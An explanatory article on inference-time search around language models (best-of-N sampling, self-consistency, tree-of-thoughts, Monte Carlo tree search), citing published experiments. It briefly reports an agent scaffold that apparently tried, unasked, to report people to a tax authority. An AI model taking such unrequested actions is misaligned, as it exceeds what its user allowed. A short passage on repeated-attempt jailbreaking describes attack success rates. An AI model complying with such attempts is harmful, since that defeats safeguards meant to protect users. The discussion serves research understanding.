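# Search recovered by wrapping heuristic language models in inference-time loops

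## What does a search loop add to a language model?

An inference-time search loop is ordinary code that calls a language model many times on one problem, scores the outputs, and either returns the best one or builds on it. Inference time is when people use a model after training. The loop adds computation at this stage without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Programmers use such loops to prove theorems, write software, answer mathematics questions and play board games. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, notes that many of them need no access to the model's internals, because the code only sends text in and reads text out.

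The core model is the language model that a loop calls, and the scaffold is the code that calls it repeatedly and handles its outputs. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the safety of such systems, uses the same terms. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, and generally excludes code that alters the model's internals, for example by training it further.

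### One pass through a language model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible continuation y. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole continuation of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

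p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

To generate an answer, a program samples a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prompt, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Sampling again from the same prompt may produce a different answer. A program can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This may still miss the most probable answer overall, because a likely first token can lead only to unlikely continuations.

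Without a search loop, a language model's competence is heuristic: it comes from learned patterns of response, not from comparing alternatives at run time. The model does rank every token at each step, but only by how likely each is to come next. The ordinary procedure never compares two finished answers or changes a token once it has been added, so an early mistake stays in the text and the rest of the answer builds on it.

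Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them, and using the results to choose one or continue from it. Older artificial intelligence textbooks use "heuristic" more narrowly, to mean a function h(n) that draws on domain knowledge to guide a search program towards more promising positions n (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*). The two senses are close, since a network's learned judgement can serve as such a guide.

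### The parts of a loop

A user might ask a core model for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The model's first attempt might only check whether the year is divisible by four, which gets 1900 wrong. A short program can wrap the request in a loop. The program sends the prompt and runs the returned code on a few test years. If a test fails, it sends the prompt again with the failure attached. The loop ends when every test passes or after ten tries.

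That loop has four parts:

- a generator, which produces candidates (here the core model);
- a verifier, which scores or accepts them (here the tests);
- a rule for what to try next (send the failure back and ask again);
- a rule for stopping (success, or ten tries).

A programmer can change any one of these parts and keep the rest. The verifier may be a program, a proof checker, a trained network or the core model itself. Welleck and colleagues illustrate the last case with a few lines of code that request five proofs of a theorem by contradiction and five by induction, then ask the same model which of the ten attempts is best. Wei and colleagues divide the loop slightly differently, into the search mechanism, the evaluation signal and the transitions. A transition turns one state into the next, which for text usually means adding one more step of reasoning to the working so far.

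The benefit of a search loop depends heavily on its verifier. If the core model writes a correct function one time in five and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one correct function about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a program that picks one of the ten at random is still right only 20% of the time. The extra samples help only if something can distinguish correct functions from incorrect ones. If the core model never writes a correct function from the original prompt, more samples from that prompt won't help, but adding the error message to the prompt might, because it changes the distribution of the model's outputs.

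The verifier also determines what the loop selects for. If the only test years are 2023 and 2024, the faulty function passes and the loop stops. Welleck and colleagues represent this gap in their notation. They start from what the user would find acceptable, introduce a reward function as a proxy for that, and then introduce a scoring function, the only one of the three available to the loop, as a proxy for the reward.

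A search loop doesn't change the core model. Wei and colleagues contrast the reward in a search, which guides only one attempt at one problem, with the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights and so carries over to later problems. After a search, the core model on its own is as likely as before to write a leap-year function that gets 1900 wrong.

### The same network with and without search

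Games make it unusually easy to isolate what search adds, because the same network can play with or without it. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind (2017) described as a neural network combined with "a powerful search algorithm".

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how a neural network and a search program work together. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. A separate program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses running statistics on how well each branch has done to decide which branches to explore. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has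 seldom visited. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it runs the network there once and uses its estimate of the chance of winning to update the average score of every move along the path. After many simulations, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each one.

Silver and colleagues rated both versions in a tournament that allowed five seconds of thinking per move. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With the search it reached 5,185. A 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, and the gap here is 2,130 points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with search. This is an extrapolation, since ratings so far apart depend on results against programs in between.

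Heuristic play can be very good even without search. The bare network's Elo rating of 3,055 was just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

Two features of this case make it an imperfect guide to language models. First, DeepMind ran the search in every position of the training games, then trained the network to move its probabilities towards the search's choices. The network's 3,055 rating therefore already reflects a good deal of what it learned from search, and the experiment measures only the effect of removing search during play. Second, Go has exact rules, so the program can simulate any line of play perfectly and score any finished game, whereas a core model drafting a legal argument has no comparable way to simulate or score its options.

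In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) later repeated the comparison with something much nearer to a language model. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, only on games written as text. For chess, the training data included move evaluations from Stockfish, a strong conventional engine. They reported the following chess ratings:

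| Player | Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random play-outs, no network | 100 | 805 |
| Network alone | none | 2,923 |
| Network with tree search | 100 | 2,988 |
| Network with tree search | 2,000 | 3,209 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the figures for the searching versions are not accurate, because they anchored the scale to ratings from fast games that those versions were too slow to play. The ordering is still informative. A hundred simulations without a trained network produced a very poor player. When added to an already strong network, a hundred simulations gained only 65 points, and 2,000 gained nearly 300. A much larger share of the strength came from the learned judgement than in Go. The two experiments differ in game, network and budget, so they don't establish a general ratio between the two contributions. The chess network had also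 learned from the evaluations of an engine that itself searches.

### Loops that answer and loops that act

The leap-year loop can discard a bad attempt and lose only computing time, as can a chess program, which considers thousands of moves and plays one. An agent loop cannot. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, offers the wording "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The core model outputs a request for an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page. The scaffold carries out the action and puts the result into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition ends it.

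An agent loop acts on the world between model calls. *Scaffolded LLMs* recounts a claim by the British tax lawyer Dan Neidle about AutoGPT, an early agent scaffold. He had set it to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, and by his account it then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. A program searching for an answer could have generated "report them" as one of twenty candidates and rejected it, but an agent loop that carries out each action as it is proposed has no step for comparing and rejecting candidates.

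So an agent loop need not search, but many do because programmers build checks into them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists verification loops among the usual components of an agent's scaffold. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests and tries again does the same thing as the leap-year program, but with real files. A useful way to distinguish the two kinds of loop is to check whether a failed candidate leaves a lasting change outside the program.

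People who write about agents mostly say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Some use "scaffold" for what a programmer assembles before the run and "harness" for the code that executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because running agents keep reassembling the scaffold anyway. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a study that held the core model fixed across 35 releases of agent harnesses to isolate the harness's effect on quality. It notes that an update to the harness alone can change which tools are available or when the reasoning loop ends. It also notes that developers reportedly tune some models during training for particular harnesses, in which case the model and harness are not really independent.

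The idea of a heuristic core inside a searching scaffold is an idealisation for another reason: it suits reasoning models less well than models that answer straight away in a few lines. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, and in that working a model can try an approach, find the flaw and start again, all within one call.

### Where the goal lies, and what happens to the risks

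Even in the leap-year program, it is unclear where the goal is. The instruction to continue until the tests pass is in a few lines of the scaffold. Without those lines, the core model would still write leap-year functions, but some would be wrong and nothing would make it keep trying until one was right. The scaffold cannot write any function on its own. Under one common definition, a system is goal-directed if it would change its behaviour to keep reaching an outcome when circumstances changed. The model and scaffold together arguably meet this definition, since different tests would lead them to produce different code. It is much less clear that either does alone, and there are rival definitions.

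A search loop changes a language model's risks as well as its abilities. AISafety.info notes that a scaffold typically passes its reasoning around as text or code, which people can read, while most of what happens inside the network remains opaque. It also warns that a scaffold using more computation puts more optimisation pressure on the gap between what its metric rewards and what people want, and so can do worse than one using less. Safety evaluators who test only the core model will underestimate what it can do in use, since users will wrap it in whatever scaffold makes it more powerful.

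## How do best-of-N sampling and self-consistency choose an answer?

The simplest search loops independently sample many complete answers to one prompt, without building a tree, and return one of them. The two standard versions are best-of-N sampling, which returns the answer that a verifier scores highest, and self-consistency, which returns the final answer that comes up most often.

### Choosing by a score

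Best-of-N sampling has three steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the core model N times, sampling at random so that the answers differ.
2. Run the verifier on every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, return any answer it accepts.

Suppose the core model gets a particular problem right with probability p on each try. Every try starts afresh from the same prompt, so the tries are independent, and the chance that all N are wrong is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

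1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample is independently right with probability p = 0.05, the chance that all N = 50 samples are wrong is (1 − p)^N, or about 0.08, so at least one is right about 92% of the time. Getting from 92% to 99% takes another 40 samples. Coverage is the share of problems in a set with at least one right sample, and no method of choosing among the samples can get a larger share right.

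The best-known early experiment on this method comes from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team assembled GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps each. They trained a GPT-3 model briefly on 7,500 of the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A program then labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the loop returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

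With 6-billion-parameter models as generator and verifier, the loop did slightly better than a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The loop takes less computation to train, but judging by parameter count, generating 100 answers and checking each one takes around seven times as much computation as generating one answer with the large model.

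The samples also have to differ from one another. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for longer, its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries soon fell sharply because the model had become overconfident and kept giving much the same solutions. They therefore stopped after two passes through the training data.

### What a verifier's mistakes cost

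The coverage formula describes success only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. Take the same problem, with p = 0.05, and a verifier that accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. A sample is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Among accepted answers, the share that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

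If f is 5%, this comes to 0.05 / 0.0975, or about 51%. If f is 1%, it rises to 84%. The expression doesn't include N, so more sampling can't raise this ceiling. A small N lowers the overall success rate, because the loop may find nothing to accept.

| Samples (N) | At least one is right | Returned answer is right, f = 5% | Returned answer is right, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 39% |
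| 50 | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 51% | 84% |

For a 99% ceiling on this problem, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Harder problems require f, the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts, to be even lower. If the core model is right once in a thousand tries and f is 1%, only about 9% of accepted answers are right.

The calculation is optimistic about the verifier in one respect, because it assumes that the verifier's errors fall at random and that all accepted answers count equally. Choosing by a graded score favours wrong answers that look convincing, and a larger sample is more likely to contain such an answer. Selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality drops is called overoptimisation. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed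 to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by having several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of votes was three to five when the loop drew 100 solutions, and about 30 when it drew 3,200.

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model it is judging. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier for one of Google's PaLM 2 models on a public set of human judgements about solutions written by GPT-4. Even plain best-of-N sampling could easily exploit the verifier's errors. The researchers suspected that the two models' solutions differed too much, so they trained a new verifier on PaLM 2's own output.

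### Choosing by agreement

Self-consistency needs no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The steps are:

1. Prompt the core model with a few worked examples that show the reasoning.
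2. Sample many solutions at random.
3. Extract the final answer from each, for instance the number after "The answer is".
4. Discard the reasoning, count the answers and return the commonest.

Self-consistency relies on there being many ways to reach a right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding, which follows a single line of reasoning, overlooked the second stop's position and gave 40 miles between the stops. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the correct answer of 25 miles.

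In terms of probability, the chance that the model gives an answer a to a question x is the sum over every line of reasoning r that could lead there:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r, a | x)

An answer can have the highest total probability even if the most probable single line of reasoning leads to a different answer. There are too many lines of reasoning to add up all their probabilities, but counting how often each answer appears among the samples estimates its total.

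With enough samples, voting selects the answer with the highest total probability, even if it is wrong. Suppose the right answer has 5% of the probability, one wrong answer has 20%, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Fifty samples will contain, on average, two or three copies of the right answer and ten of the popular wrong one. The right answer wins the vote less than 1% of the time, while a single sample would be right 5% of the time. With fifty samples and a sound verifier, best-of-N sampling solves the same problem 92% of the time, because it needs only one copy of the right answer.

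Voting does very well when the right answer is much more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of samples are right and no wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, a vote among 40 samples is nearly always right, without a verifier. But voting only draws on the answers the core model already tends to give, so it can't add new information the way running a test can.

Wang and colleagues tested it on four families of model without training any of them further. They sampled 40 solutions per question and averaged over ten runs. On GSM8K the results were:

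| Core model | One greedy answer | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Models that were already right fairly often improved more. On a task that asked for the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with either one answer or 40. The models that did improve got most of their gain from the first five or ten samples.

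Wang and colleagues also tried picking the solution that the model rated most probable, which improved accuracy much less than voting with the same number of samples. Weighting each vote by the solution's probability, adjusted for length, didn't improve on an unweighted vote. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weights and 74.4% without them. The model gave its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability, so the number of solutions that reached an answer was a much better guide to whether it was correct.

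The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so a program can treat a low share as a warning. In the example above, the popular wrong answer would win with about a fifth of the votes, low enough to raise suspicion.

Self-consistency requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs or programs will rarely match word for word, so counting exact matches would find no majority. Wang and colleagues limit the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggest it could extend to open-ended text given a good test of whether two texts agree.

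Snell and colleagues combined the two criteria. They added up the verifier's scores for all solutions that shared a final answer, then returned the answer with the largest total. An answer can therefore win through frequency, high scores, or a mixture of both.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far sampling goes with a very large budget, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. It separated coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct answers.

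Coverage kept rising with more samples for almost every model and task. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of that rise may be lucky guessing, because any sample with the right final answer counted. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 samples.

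The most quoted result in "Large Language Monkeys" concerns SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. However, the 56% is coverage, the share of bugs for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with a new bug often has no test for the fix yet.

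Without a ready-made verifier, a loop can generate a correct answer and still fail to select it. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers with a majority vote, a reward model (a trained network that scores outputs) and a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

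Voting was bound to stop improving as samples were added, since a right answer that turns up once in a thousand samples never becomes the most common. The reward model also failed, although it could in principle recognise a rare good solution. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the right answer and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, even on problems that the model seldom solved. The rare right answers were therefore mostly not flukes, and a better verifier would have had valid solutions to recognise.

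Automatic tests were also imperfect. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the set of programming problems, 122 had known Python solutions, and for 35 of these, supposedly correct solutions failed the tests. Tests that reject correct answers waste samples, and accepting wrong answers limits how accurate the method can be.

When the tests were usable, sampling could be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs and cost $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. These are 2024 prices, and the comparison again depends on having a way to identify which of the five attempts worked.

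### Why average coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues noticed that coverage grew regularly with the number of samples, often following a power law. This is odd given the formula at the start, which implies that the chance of failure on a single problem shrinks exponentially, because each extra sample multiplies it by 1 − p. Under a power law, failure shrinks far more slowly, by a constant factor each time the number of samples doubles.

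In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle. They confirmed that every individual problem follows the exponential. The power law appears only in the average, because of differences between problems.

Suppose p, the chance that one sample solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark. The average chance that k samples all fail is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). On average, nine samples leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 samples leave 1%. The average failure rate follows a power law in k, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

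After k samples, most of the unsolved problems are those whose chance p of being solved by a single sample is below roughly 1/k, because problems with a higher p would probably have been solved already. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many problems have p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. If p is spread evenly, b = 1. If very hard problems are more common, b is smaller and the failure rate falls more slowly.

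The theory also explains an exception to the power law. In jailbreaking, an attacker tries many variants of a forbidden request until the model complies. For most of the models tested, the average success rate of these attacks also followed a power law in the number of attempts, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Every test prompt eventually worked on that model within the budget, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the average down.

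This is useful for forecasting. By fitting the spread of single-attempt success rates, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the usual method in tests on synthetic data. But extra samples mostly help on problems where p is tiny, which is where a fallible verifier does worst. In the example with f at 1%, the ceiling was 84% for p = 0.05 and 9% for p = 0.001. Taking many samples therefore requires a better verifier than taking a few.

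### More samples or a larger model

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to sample more from a smaller one. Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, compared the two options on 500 MATH questions. They ran the smaller model with search at inference time and took one greedy answer per question from a model with about 14 times as many parameters.

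Making the comparison fair requires some arithmetic. A larger model costs more to train as well as to run, so the developer who keeps the small model can put the whole saving into sampling. How many extra samples this buys depends on how much the model will be used. Snell and colleagues express this as R, the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in the initial training. If the larger model is M times the size, matching its total cost lets the smaller one spend

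M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much computation per question as a single answer takes. With M = 14, the budget is about 258 answers per question when R is 0.16, about 63 when R is 0.79, and only about 16 when R is 22. A model that millions of people will use heavily has little training cost to save per question, so the larger model looks better.

The results followed this pattern, and difficulty mattered as much as usage. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the small model got each one right. On easy and medium questions, or under light use, giving the small model extra computation at inference time generally beat using the larger model. On hard questions, or under heavy use, the larger model usually won. No search method made much progress at the hardest level, as expected from the coverage formula when p is close to zero.

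They also found that the best strategy depends on how hard the question is. They trained a version of the model to revise its previous answers, and easy questions gained most when the whole computation budget went to successive revisions. Harder questions did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. About 38% of right answers turned wrong at the next revision, so the loop still had to use a vote or a verifier to pick an answer from the sequence. Choosing the best strategy for each level of difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-N sampling with up to four times less computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That comparison excludes the computation needed to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question in this experiment.

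### Sampling from reasoning models

The core models in these four experiments wrote fairly short solutions. A reasoning model works at greater length, so p is higher and each sample uses more tokens. A vote among 40 samples takes 20,000 tokens if each solution takes 500, but 400,000 if a reasoning model uses 10,000 per answer. The developer could have used those 400,000 tokens for longer working instead.

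The gain from voting depends on how p, the chance that a single sample is correct, varies across questions, as well as on its average. Suppose a reasoning model scores 90% on a benchmark with one sample per question. If it has a 90% chance of getting each question right, a vote among five samples raises its score to at least 99%. If it instead always solves the same 90% of questions and never solves the rest, the vote adds nothing and uses five times the compute.

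*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares well-known strategies under identical conditions on eight open models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, and four reasoning datasets, using over 30 billion generated tokens. No strategy was best in every case. Reasoning models fell into two groups, short-horizon and long-horizon, according to how the quality of their reasoning varied with its length and the difficulty of the problem. For a given type of model, the best achievable performance rose steadily with the compute budget. This is limited support for best-of-N or voting in particular, because it describes the best strategy at each budget, which can change from one budget to the next.

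Sampling and scoring can also let an ordinary small model compete with a reasoning model. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search strategy beat two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on a 500-question MATH test and on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The paper also reports that the smaller system was more efficient at inference. The best strategy again depended on the core model, the difficulty of the question and the process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Both tests use mathematics questions with short, checkable answers, which are the easiest kind to vote on and to train a verifier for. The result is weak evidence of how well the same loop would draft a contract, and it doesn't show how much voting improves a strong reasoning model per token.

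## How do tree-of-thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search work on text?

Best-of-N sampling and self-consistency choose only among finished answers, so a mistake in the first line of a solution wastes the computation used on the rest. A tree search also scores unfinished answers, so it can abandon a bad first line early and use the computation on a better one. Tree-of-thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) are the best-known ways of doing this with a language model, and they differ mainly in how they choose which partial answer to extend next.

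### How text becomes a tree

The root of the tree is the prompt. Each branch adds a piece of text, and the node at its end holds the result. To return to an earlier node, the program sends that node's text to the core model again. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* that this avoids the need for a model of the environment, which tree search often requires elsewhere to undo a step.

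The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues sorts these trees by what a node contains:

- a partial trace, meaning all the working so far, so that a scorer sees each step in context;
- a single step and the state it starts from, which gives the scorer less to read;
- a whole draft, in which case each branch is a revision and the tree holds rival answers.

For the leap-year function, a partial trace might be its first two lines. A whole-draft node would be a complete function, and its children would be attempts to correct it. Smaller pieces let the search catch mistakes sooner but add more nodes.

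The core model usually proposes the branches. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to prompt for them. If there are many possible next steps, such as different plans for an essay, the program sends the same prompt several times and takes independent samples. If there are few, independent samples would repeat one another, so the program asks for a list of different steps in one call. The paper calls each step a thought, which should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates but large enough to judge. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to write coherently in one go.

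Process scoring rates each node, or step, as it appears, while outcome scoring waits for a finished answer and credits the result to the steps that led to it. The tests in the leap-year loop can score only outcomes, because an unfinished function won't run. If the core model does the scoring, it can rate an unfinished plan, but it may miss the same errors it missed when writing the plan's steps.

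### Tree-of-thoughts on the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once, to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Every solution takes three steps, since each operation replaces two numbers with one. Yao and colleagues treated each step as a thought and searched breadth first, which means that the program takes all the surviving candidates one step further before it goes any deeper. On this puzzle the search could run as follows:

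1. The program gives GPT-4 the four numbers and asks for possible next steps. The list might include 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. For each candidate, the program asks GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. GPT-4 answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program samples this judgement three times.
3. The program keeps the five best candidates and drops the others.
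4. It repeats the process from each survivor. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which deserves a "sure". The step 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which can't make 24.
5. The last step gives 4 × 6 = 24, and the program returns the equation.

The candidate 4 + 9 = 13 is a dead end because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought solutions had already failed in the first step, within three symbols such as "4 + 9".

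Yao and colleagues tested 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023, with these results:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer without working | 7.3% |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 chain-of-thought answers | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with a signal whenever the answer was wrong | 27% |
| At least one right among 100 answers without working | 33% |
| At least one right among 100 chain-of-thought answers | 49% |
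| Tree-of-thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree-of-thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The strictest comparison is with the 49%, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is correct and so assumes a perfect verifier. Those chains used about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle, against 5,500 for the tree search, so the extra success came from using a similar number of tokens differently.

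The Game of 24 has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to choose the three operations, and an ordinary program can try them all almost instantly. The experiment shows how much a search loop helped a 2023 model that answered in a few lines, on a task chosen because that model was bad at it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting already scored 86%, and a simple version of tree-of-thoughts reached 90%. Results also depended heavily on the core model. With the weaker GPT-3.5 both proposing and rating steps, tree-of-thoughts solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. It solved 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, and 31% with the roles reversed.

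The core model's ratings can also cut off the right branch. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty crosswords on a five-by-five grid. The search went depth first, following the most promising word until GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had become impossible, then backing up. It got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles, while one-pass methods got under 16% of the words. But crosswords use rare words, and GPT-4 took the obsolete "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search reached the full solution of four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed. It returned only one of the four, because its rule for choosing a final grid was poor, and on average it did worse than with pruning.

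Some tasks have no intermediate steps that a model can judge as possible or impossible. For a short piece of creative writing, the program had GPT-4 draft five plans and vote five times on the best, then write five passages from that plan and vote again. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage to a chain-of-thought passage in 41, preferred the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the rest similar. When GPT-4 scored passages out of ten, an ordinary draft that it had simply been asked to revise did about as well as the tree's passage, 7.67 against 7.56.

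### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Tree-of-thoughts, in the breadth-first form, rates a node when it appears and never revisits a candidate that it has dropped. MCTS, which AlphaGo Zero used to pick its moves, can return to any branch as later results change the averages. In Go, half the moves belong to an opponent. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain that the version for language models has a single player, looking for a good sequence of steps, and that a reward suited to the task replaces winning and losing. Each round has four phases:

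1. Selection. The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expansion. The core model proposes several next steps from that node, and the program adds each one to the tree.
3. Simulation. The program continues from a new node to a finished answer, without weighing every alternative as carefully, and obtains a reward.
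4. Backpropagation. The program passes the reward back up the path and updates the visit count and value of every node on it.

The rule for selection balances two aims: to use the branches that have done well, and to try those that the search has barely explored. At each level the program picks the child with the highest

mean value + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is large for a child with few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate. Programmers call this rule UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

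Take a parent with 10 visits and two children. Child A has a mean value of 0.6 over 7 visits, and child B has a mean of 0.5 over 3 visits. With c = 1, the scores are

A: 0.6 + √(ln 10 / 7) ≈ 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17

B: 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38

The rule picks B, although A has the better record, because three visits are weak evidence about B. If the next run through B earns a reward of 0, B's mean falls to 0.375 over 4 visits and its score falls to 1.15. A's score rises slightly to 1.19, since the parent now has 11 visits, and the search returns to A. If the run earns a reward of 1, B's score rises to 1.40 and the search picks B again.

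If c were below about 0.33, the rule would have chosen A in the first place. If c were 0, it would follow the best average so far, even though that average might come from one lucky run.

### Average or maximum

The usual backup, meaning the update in the fourth phase, is a running average. If a node has just received its nth visit and the new reward is r, then

new mean = (old mean × (n − 1) + r) / n

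Some systems keep the best reward found below a node instead of the average. If three runs through a node earn 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.33 and the maximum is 1. The maximum is the better summary when the reward comes from a reliable test, because one working program solves the problem no matter how many others fail. But when the reward is a noisy estimate, the maximum favors runs whose rewards were overestimated. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend maximum backups for code with tests, and averages for mathematics, where rewards vary more from run to run. For searches that retrieve documents and then reason from them, their guide suggests taking the minimum, since one bad step ruins the whole chain of reasoning.

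### RAP: the core model as simulator and judge

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which gives nearly every job in MCTS to one model. They used LLaMA-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters. RAP uses one prompt to get possible actions from the model and another to get its prediction of the state that follows an action, so the model also serves as the simulator. The rewards come largely from the model too.

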